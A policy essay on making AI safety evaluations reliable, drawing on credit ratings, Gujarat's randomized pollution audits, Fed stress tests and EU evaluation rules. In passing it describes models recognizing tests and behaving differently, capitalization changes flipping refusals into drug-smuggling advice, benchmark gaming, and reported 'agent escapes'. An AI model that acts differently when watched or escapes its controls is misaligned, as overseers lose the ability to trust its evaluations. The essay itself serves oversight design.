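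Issuers could also shop for ratings by asking several agencies for a preliminary view and then hiring the most generous. If three agencies are honest and their errors are independent with a standard deviation of one grade, the highest of their ratings will be 0.85 grades too high on average. The best of several test runs overstates a model's ability for the same reason. Shopping also gives each agency a reason to become more generous, because an agency stricter than its competitors loses business.

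*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) summarizes two studies that suggest the prospect of business influenced credit rating agencies. Griffin and Tang found that, within one agency, the team monitoring existing securities made more accurate judgments than the team rating new business. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

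The worst failures involved securities backed by American home loans. The government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated AAA in 2006. Ratings shopping and conflicts of interest were part of the reason, but the agencies' models also greatly underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once.

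### Taking ratings out of the law

The Dodd-Frank Act ordered federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and find other measures of risk. Bank supervisors replaced the ratings with formulas and, for foreign governments' debt, with country risk scores from an international organization. This took years because no single substitute was as convenient.

The change removed much of the ratings' direct legal value under federal law but had less effect on the market. Issuers still pay for ratings, the three largest agencies still produce more than 90% of them, and many private investment contracts still require a minimum grade.

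In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015), Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang found that after the act, agencies rated corporate bonds lower, gave more false warnings and issued less informative downgrades. They attribute this to another part of the act, which made it easier to penalize and sue agencies. Agencies are criticized more for missing a default than for giving an unnecessary warning, so greater liability made them more cautious but not more accurate.

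Liability also led rating agencies to withhold ratings. The act exposed them to lawsuits over ratings that appeared in a bond's official sale document, so in July 2010 the agencies refused to let issuers include their ratings there. SEC rules required ratings in many offerings of securities backed by loans, so public sales stopped. The SEC restarted the market within days by letting Ford's finance company leave the ratings out. If a law makes outside AI evaluators liable for their conclusions, they too may become overcautious or refuse to let their findings be published.

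A substitute for ratings can be worse than the ratings. In 2009, American state insurance regulators replaced credit ratings of mortgage securities with loss estimates from firms they hired. This removed the conflict of interest, but the regulators also stopped requiring capital for unexpected losses on those securities. Bo Becker, Marcus Opp and Farzad Saidi found in *Regulatory Forbearance in the US Insurance Industry* (2022) that insurers then became much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded assets.

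### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when the firm under examination no longer chooses and pays the examiner, which none of these changes to credit ratings did. Since 1996, the state's High Court had required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visited three times a year and measured pollutants in the factory's air and wastewater. The factory hired and paid the auditor.

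The system had strong safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed technical degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, could decertify auditors who filed false reports. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, and a proper audit of a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

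Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan designed an alternative with the board. They took all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half in a new system for two years, 2009 and 2010. The new system differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant.
- A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
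- Engineers from independent colleges visited without warning and repeated 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to some plants under the old system and found that the auditors there had understated pollution. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. Auditors reported 73% of plants at 75% to 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the engineers' measurements. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

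Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. Because the auditors were the same, the improvement came from the incentives. Auditors under the new system still made some false reports. They placed 39% of plants just below the limit for smoke particles, where the engineers found only 14%.

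About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the new system than in the comparison group, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were real.

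The worst polluters made nearly all the cuts, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Plants slightly over the limit made few cuts because they had little to fear from an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

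The experiment could not show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them, but there are some clues. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began. At plants under the old system, auditors became more accurate when the engineers had recently checked one of their audits of such a plant. The researchers doubt that higher pay alone would have worked, since an auditor whom nobody checks can keep the extra money without reporting more accurately.

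Auditors still scheduled their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls properly just for that day, and about 30% of plants in each group filed no report. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might have made deals with the engineers who checked them. Even so, the researchers tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant and costs of $1,300.

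Gujarat adopted random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks across the state in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that software now chooses the auditors, so neither companies nor officials can influence the choice. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) extended random assignment to a new national system of environmental audits in August 2025. But the national rules leave fees to later guidelines, and one clause still mentions audits assigned by a project's owner. If owners can use that clause to pick their own auditors, they can avoid random assignment, the most important part of Gujarat's system.

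### What this implies for auditors of AI companies

AI companies mostly choose their own evaluators, as Gujarat's factories did. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the White House Accord promises outside auditors but does not settle who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai, whose own firm sells AI assessments, recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent quality reviews. Gujarat already had qualifications, certification and limits on how long an auditor could serve a plant, but its audits were still unreliable. Independent quality review resembles the engineers' repeat visits and looks like the most promising of these recommendations.

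METR refuses payment, which removes one source of pressure, but an unpaid evaluator still needs the company's permission to see its next model. In Gujarat, a plant could not turn away the auditor assigned to it. An equivalent for AI would have to prevent the provider from choosing the evaluator as well as from controlling the fee.

Random assignment of auditors would be harder in AI. The Gujarat experiment drew on 34 to 42 audit firms a year, and any of them could test a chimney's emissions. Few organizations can test a frontier model for dangerous biological knowledge, and each needs time to learn how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than one year in fields where getting to know a client is costly. They also note that an auditor's reputation matters more in a market with few auditors, but that American financial auditing shows reputation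 alone is not enough.

AI evaluators' work is also harder to check than pollution auditors' work. Gujarat could pay auditors according to how closely their readings matched, because two engineers who sample the same pipe should get similar results. But two good red teams may find different flaws in the same model, and a bonus for agreement would discourage them from looking in unusual places. A second tester can still rerun a fixed set of questions on the same version of the model, or look for flaws that the first team should have found.

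More truthful audits reduced pollution mainly at plants that expected the regulator to act on them. Gujarat's pollution control board had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment. No AI regulator has yet penalized a provider over an evaluation result, so independent auditors might make evaluation reports more accurate well before they improve the safety of the models.

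## Which safeguards keep evaluation results informative?

An honest auditor is of little use if the test poorly predicts how a model behaves after release. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that safety benchmarks in general have this flaw. If they are right, even a benchmark that nobody has gamed is a poor basis for rules.

Benchmark results are harder to generalize from than crash test results. Engineers understand the physics of a collision, so they can expect a car that withstands a crash at 100 kilometers per hour to withstand one at any lower speed. Nobody has a comparable theory of what causes an AI model's answers. A model may refuse a dangerous request because of some accidental feature of the wording, so a tester cannot infer that it will refuse the same request in different words.

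Stanovsky and colleagues took 160 dangerous requests from AIR-Bench, a benchmark based on government rules and company policies. They generated 20 versions of each, changing only the formatting and the instructions around the request, and collected 35,200 answers from 11 models. Most models' safety scores differed by at least 5 percentage points between the best and worst versions, and Mixtral 8x7B's differed by as much as 20. Sometimes changing a few letters from lower to upper case turned a refusal into advice on smuggling drugs.

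Some of the smaller differences could be luck. If a model is equally likely to refuse or answer each of 16 of the 160 requests, the best and worst scores from 20 runs with identical wording would typically be about 5 points apart, so luck is unlikely to explain a 20-point difference. But all 11 models were fairly small and available for anyone to download, and the experiment did not measure how any of them behaved after release. It shows that a score from a single wording can change substantially when the wording changes. Testers can partly fix this by using many wordings and reporting the worst result as well as the average.

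Stanovsky and colleagues propose that regulators classify uses of AI by risk instead of relying on benchmarks. In high-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis or court decisions, a human expert would have to stay involved, and auditors would examine the system's real outputs. Lower-risk uses, such as summarizing text, would need only warnings and disclaimers. This approach would suit a hospital, but it would do much less to stop someone from using a general chatbot to plan an attack, because the danger then comes from the user.

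For that kind of risk, a test before release is better at finding danger than at ruling it out. One working exploit proves that a model can write one, even if nobody understands how. A clean result is weaker evidence, because a model that refuses all 300 requests in a random sample could still have a true failure rate of about 1%, and attackers do not choose their requests at random. Tests can also disprove specific claims. If a provider says its safeguards block a known attack, an outsider can show otherwise by getting the attack to work. The objection is therefore a strong argument against treating a good score as permission to release a model, but hardly an argument against investigating a bad one.

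### Private questions

A regulator can check for test preparation with a holdout, a set of private questions, because a provider cannot train on questions it has never seen. Suppose a model gets 90% of 500 public questions right but only 75% of 500 private ones. The 15-point difference has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so it is too large to be due to chance. A comparison with the federal NAEP test showed in much the same way that Kentucky's reading scores were inflated. The drawback is that someone has to write the private questions and keep them secret.

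The comparison also fails if the private questions measure something different. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) explores this in a simulation where six AI providers compete for 51 groups of customers over 40 rounds. Language models play the providers, the funders and the regulator. Each provider has six abilities, such as reasoning, coding and knowledge, and each of 13 benchmarks measures a weighted mix of them. The researchers tracked the gap between a provider's score on a benchmark and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs most closely match that benchmark.

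When Dave and colleagues replaced public benchmarks with private ones, the gap narrowed on ten benchmarks and widened on three, which covered instruction-following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap on those three widened in all ten runs of the simulation.

This happened because the private versions weighted the abilities differently. Suppose a public medical benchmark counts knowledge for 65% of the score and reasoning for 35%. A model with 60 points for knowledge and 80 for reasoning scores 67. If the private version counts both equally, the same model scores 70, although it is no more useful to a doctor. A model with the opposite strengths would fall from 73 to 70, and its gap would also narrow without any improvement.

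Dave and colleagues chose these differences in weighting themselves. In a version of the simulation with rule-based providers, the weighting accounted for 93% to 96% of the change in the gap, so providers' responses to secrecy had little effect on it. When the private benchmarks kept the public weights, each gap widened in 40% to 70% of runs, roughly what chance would produce. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about whether secrecy discourages gaming. For this reason, a regulator should first run both versions of a test on models that could not have prepared for either. If those models do consistently better on one version, a later gap between the two is not good evidence of preparation.

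### Replacing worn-out tests

Private questions eventually leak, and models master even those that don't, so someone has to keep writing new ones. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five people who build safety benchmarks on subjects such as mental health and bias. Only one regularly updated a benchmark. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to, although the group was well aware of leaks and saturation. The one who made regular updates estimates an expiration date for each dataset, because they consider a question valid only until its author shares it.

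The others blamed the cost and the lack of any reward. One had posted a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether any developer used it. Those in industry did not use published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations. They relied on red teaming, user logs and feedback, which they could keep adapting.

A sample of five people, recruited mainly through the researchers' contacts, cannot show how common this neglect is, and none of the five focused on weapons or cyberattacks. But the two reasons they gave are believable, and a regulator that relies on a benchmark could remove both by paying for its upkeep and telling its developers how officials use it.

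Replacing a test makes it harder to compare new models with old ones. When Anthropic updated its virology test, for example, two of its models swapped places in the ranking. A regulator can preserve the comparison by running several older models on both tests before retiring the old test, as long as providers keep those models available.

### How much should a regulator reveal?

Secrecy is harder to defend once a test has legal consequences, as the US Federal Reserve found with its yearly stress test of large banks. The Fed uses its own models to estimate each bank's losses in a hypothetical severe recession, and bases part of the bank's capital requirement on the result. In 2024 several business groups sued, claiming that keeping the models secret violated the law on how federal agencies make rules, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency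 and accountability*. Hintze (2026) reports that the groups also blamed the models for volatile and sometimes unjust results, and that the biggest banks had wanted disclosure for years.

The Fed largely gave way in October 2025, when it invited comments on its models, its method of designing hypothetical recessions and the recession it planned to use in 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2025). A staff memo, *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Federal Reserve, 2025), also recommended guides for setting more of the variables in each recession, which should make future scenarios easier to predict.

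In February, the Federal Reserve (2026) adopted a stress-test recession scenario very similar to the one banks had seen three months earlier. Seeing it early gave banks little immediate advantage, because the Fed left the related capital requirements unchanged until 2027. On September 30, the Fed's board voted 6–1 to seek comments on the test's models and recession scenarios every year and to average results over two years, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026).

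A bank that knows the Fed's models can look for their mistakes. Suppose a model predicts a 10% loss on loans to office owners and a 4% loss on loans to hotels, but both would actually lose 7%. A bank that moves $10 billion from offices to hotels lowers its predicted loss by $600 million without becoming any safer. If many banks do the same, they all become exposed to losses on hotel loans, which the model underestimates.

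Averaging over two years reduces the effect of luck in any one year, but only half of a sudden rise in a bank's risk shows up in the first year's average.

There is still a good case for disclosure, because outsiders cannot find errors in a secret model and a bank cannot effectively contest a number without knowing how the Fed calculated it. It is too early to tell whether banks will exploit what they learn. Full disclosure would be riskier for AI evaluations, since a provider can train directly on published questions, while a bank has to rearrange real loans to improve its result. An AI regulator could publish the risks it tests for, its scoring method and its retired questions while keeping current questions private. It could also let an independent expert inspect the private questions when a provider disputes a result.

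### Tests run by the regulator

Outsiders usually test a model through an API, which sends every question to the provider, so a test does not stay private if the provider's computers record it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets rules for the European Commission's own evaluations, gives the Commission a way to avoid this. The rules took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

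Under Article 2 of the regulation, the Commission can demand any access that suits the purpose of its evaluation. This can include the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure it runs on, and the ability to inspect and change the system's internal state during a conversation. Testers can receive all the access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also set a minimum connection speed so that a provider cannot hinder tests that involve thousands of questions.

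With this access, testers could do their own elicitation instead of trusting the provider's. They could also check whether the version they tested is the one on sale, and look inside the model for signs of evaluation awareness.

The Commission can also order the provider to switch off any logging of the Commission's use of the model, as far as needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Without those logs, the provider cannot train on the questions, repair only the flaws that testers looked for, or work out which risk the Commission suspects.

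Switching off logging also creates problems. Some safeguards work by monitoring conversations, so they may not operate normally without logs, and testers would have to examine them separately. The provider has no record it can use to challenge a mistaken finding, so the Commission needs to keep careful records itself. Officials also have to confirm that logging is off, which is easier on computers they can inspect than over the internet.

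The Commission can appoint outside experts from a standing list or from the Scientific Panel. It must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, which is sensible because many experienced testers have worked with providers. A provider can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

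A worrying evaluation result could lead the Commission to act quickly. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It must have preliminary evidence of an infringement, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest covered by the AI Act.

The Commission has not yet tried any of this. Its main constraint is probably staff, because access to a model's weights is useful only to people with the expertise to use them.

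### Outside evaluators

With so few staff, the Commission will have to leave most independent testing to others. Measure 3.5 of the EU Code of Practice, in the European Commission's published text, requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after release to:

- the most capable version of the model on the market;
- the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only one;
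- the written reasoning of both versions, if available.

Signatories may use the evaluators' results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and may not train models on the test inputs or outputs without the evaluators' permission. They also may not take legal or technical action, such as closing an account, against evaluators who follow certain rules. These include not deliberately disrupting the service and following the provider's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under that procedure, the provider can delay publication by at most 30 business days, unless exceptional circumstances require a longer delay, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk.

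These protections help but leave gaps. A provider is allowed to use the results to reduce risk, so it could write training examples that closely resemble the test questions without copying them. Thirty business days is six weeks, and the provider may have released a newer model by then. The Code does not define an "adequate number" of evaluators, and providers select them using their own criteria. Models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer" are exempt.

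Signatories must also have outside evaluators test the model before release. One exception is for providers that searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. The Code suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most evaluations. METR had half that for its capability tests of Claude Opus 5.5. Because the Code gives this figure only as an example, a shorter period is not automatically a breach, but it gives the AI Office a reason to ask whether evaluators had enough time.

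In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want independent auditors to examine the whole company as well as its models. Auditors would have confidential access to records and staff, and would look at security, how the company makes safety decisions, and how it uses AI internally. They would also choose their own measures rather than only confirm the results of tests the company selected.

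The proposal defines four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors at that level see more private information and rely less on the company's word. The fourth would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company, but neither it nor the third is feasible yet. Labeling audits by level would help readers distinguish a few days of questions through an API from a thorough inspection.

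Each audit conclusion would also list its assumptions and expire automatically if one stopped being true, for example because the company had replaced a safeguard. This addresses a common problem in AI, where a provider can change a product within days of a test.

To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts that would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the American board that oversees companies' financial auditors, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The Gujarat experiment supports checking auditors' work, but it combined those checks with random assignment of auditors and payment from a central fund. Brundage and colleagues call only for urgent study of other ways to pay auditors.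 Nobody has tried the full proposal, and several of its many authors work for organizations that could sell or conduct such audits.

### Registering tests in advance

Even with independent evaluators, a provider can be selective about its own results. Advance registration could prevent this. Before testing a model, the provider would tell the regulator which tests it planned to run, how many times, on which version and with how much elicitation, and which result it would treat as the main one. If the Model Report then contained one score from a test that the provider had run ten times, the regulator could ask about the other nine runs.

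Registration probably reduced selective reporting of drug trials, but it would be easier to evade in AI. A large drug trial takes months and needs many patients, so a company cannot run one secretly and register it afterward, but an AI provider can run an automated benchmark in an afternoon, look at the score and then decide whether to register it. Registration would therefore work best for slow or public tests, such as human uplift studies and red teaming by outsiders. For automated tests, the regulator would also need records of every run.

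A registration system must not discourage unplanned tests, since red teams often find dangers by following up on something unexpected. The provider could report the results of these tests too and mark them as unplanned.

The Code includes a weak form of registration. A signatory must explain in its safety framework at which points in a model's development it will run additional, simpler evaluations, and must settle the framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. But the framework needs only a high-level description of the company's methods, so it doesn't commit the company to particular tests or a set number of runs.

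Someone also has to check that the plan covers the important risks. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes the effects of the Evidence Act, a 2018 US law that required federal agencies to publish plans for evaluating their own work but gave them broad freedom to choose what to study. The Department of Labor's plan listed 26 projects for 2023–2024 but only two for 2026. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security reported 26 AI applications that affected people's rights, including facial recognition, but its 2025 plan did not mention AI. AI providers with the same freedom could register only the tests they expected to go well.

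### Incidents after release

Even complete and honest test results only predict what will happen after a model is released, so regulators need evidence from actual use to check them. Road tests provided that check for Volkswagen's diesel cars. The Code suggests several sources of such evidence, including user feedback, rewards for reporting flaws, and searches of malware and public forums for signs of misuse. It also states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report.

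Raw incident counts can be as misleading as California's disengagement figures. Suppose one provider has 50 incidents and detects 80% of them, while another has 100 and detects 20%. The first reports 40 and the second reports 20, so the second looks safer even though it had twice as many incidents. Penalties based on these counts would give both providers a reason to monitor less.

A regulator could correct the counts by having testers stage 100 harmless imitations of an incident at each provider. If the first provider notices 80 and the second 20, dividing their reported counts of 40 and 20 by those detection rates gives estimates of 50 and 100 real incidents. The method works only if staged incidents are as easy to notice as real ones. Close monitoring of conversations also reduces users' privacy somewhat, and a provider cannot monitor a model that people run on their own computers.

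Incident data are most useful for common harms, since too few catastrophes occur to measure their rate. Near misses occur more often, so they can reveal a weak safeguard earlier, but regulators often depend on companies to notice and report them. Virkkunen complained that the Commission learned from the press about some agent escapes, which suggests that companies do not always do so.

### Checking whether the tests still work

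Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco think regulators should supervise their tests as closely as they supervise AI. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, their article in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that monitoring after release is much less developed than testing before it. Regulators therefore have little evidence about which tests predict how AI behaves after release.

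They compare this with the Hubble Space Telescope, which sent back blurred images after its launch in 1990. Its mirror had the wrong shape, but the contractor's faulty measuring instruments had indicated that the shape was correct. An effective independent check would have caught the error before launch.

Gasser and colleagues want oversight bodies to check regularly whether each measure still tracks what it should. They would watch for four warning signs:

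- models suddenly reach the top of a benchmark;
- the scores of the leading models bunch together;
- scores improve but real-world results do not;
- test questions turn up in training data.

One safeguard would make every major evaluation framework expire unless someone showed that it still worked. Another would have regulators replace a single overall score with several measures that limit one another, as in China's paired refusal tests.

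Gasser and colleagues exaggerate when they write that models adapt to an evaluation while taking it. A model can recognize a test and behave differently, but its weights normally stay the same until the developer trains it again. They also write as if every measure must become less informative over time, but American crash ratings remained informative for years because carmakers usually had to build safer cars to improve their ratings.

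Their proposal is still useful, since it would catch the measures that do decay. But automatic expiration could free a provider from a test it dislikes, so a regulator should keep the old test until a replacement is ready. It is harder to find something to check a test against, because no record of real attacks can show whether a biology quiz predicts a model's usefulness to a terrorist. The best substitute may be a slower, more realistic test. If models' quiz scores kept rising but novices who used the models did no better in a laboratory, the quiz would have stopped tracking the risk.

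Ho, Martin and Tagal also want evaluation to continue after release, and they would base it on existing law. They focus on AI that US government agencies buy and use. Besides the Evidence Act, they cite a 1993 law that requires agencies to set goals and measure their performance, and purchasing rules that let the government test what it buys. Agencies could use these laws and rules to demand trials before a purchase, independent evaluation and regular checks afterward.

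A trial in Colorado tested an AI tool that helped staff establish the facts in claims for government benefits. Results looked better than past figures and the staff liked the tool, but it saved no time compared with a control group. Without the control group, officials could easily have concluded that the tool made staff faster. Trials like this can measure ordinary benefits and errors, but they are too small to detect rare disasters.

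A contract can also take away a customer's right to test a product. Ho, Martin and Tagal describe a leading law school that nearly accepted a license prohibiting any "test or review" of an AI system, but had the clause removed at the last minute. They suggest that Congress make such clauses unenforceable in government contracts for AI that affects people's rights or safety.

Ho, Martin and Tagal acknowledge that the record of these laws is discouraging. When the 1993 law tied performance measures to budgets, agencies learned to set goals they could reliably meet. The Department of Homeland Security reported that a system for identifying dangerous travelers and cargo had beaten its target on every measure. Those measures included uptime and the value of drugs seized, but not accuracy or how often the system flagged innocent people.

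Congress also gave agencies little money for this work. A commission had recommended letting agencies spend a small share of their program budgets on evaluation, but the Evidence Act left this out. The Treasury has more than 100,000 employees but fewer than five full-time evaluation staff. A central office that had completed over 120 evaluations for agencies since 2015 no longer exists.
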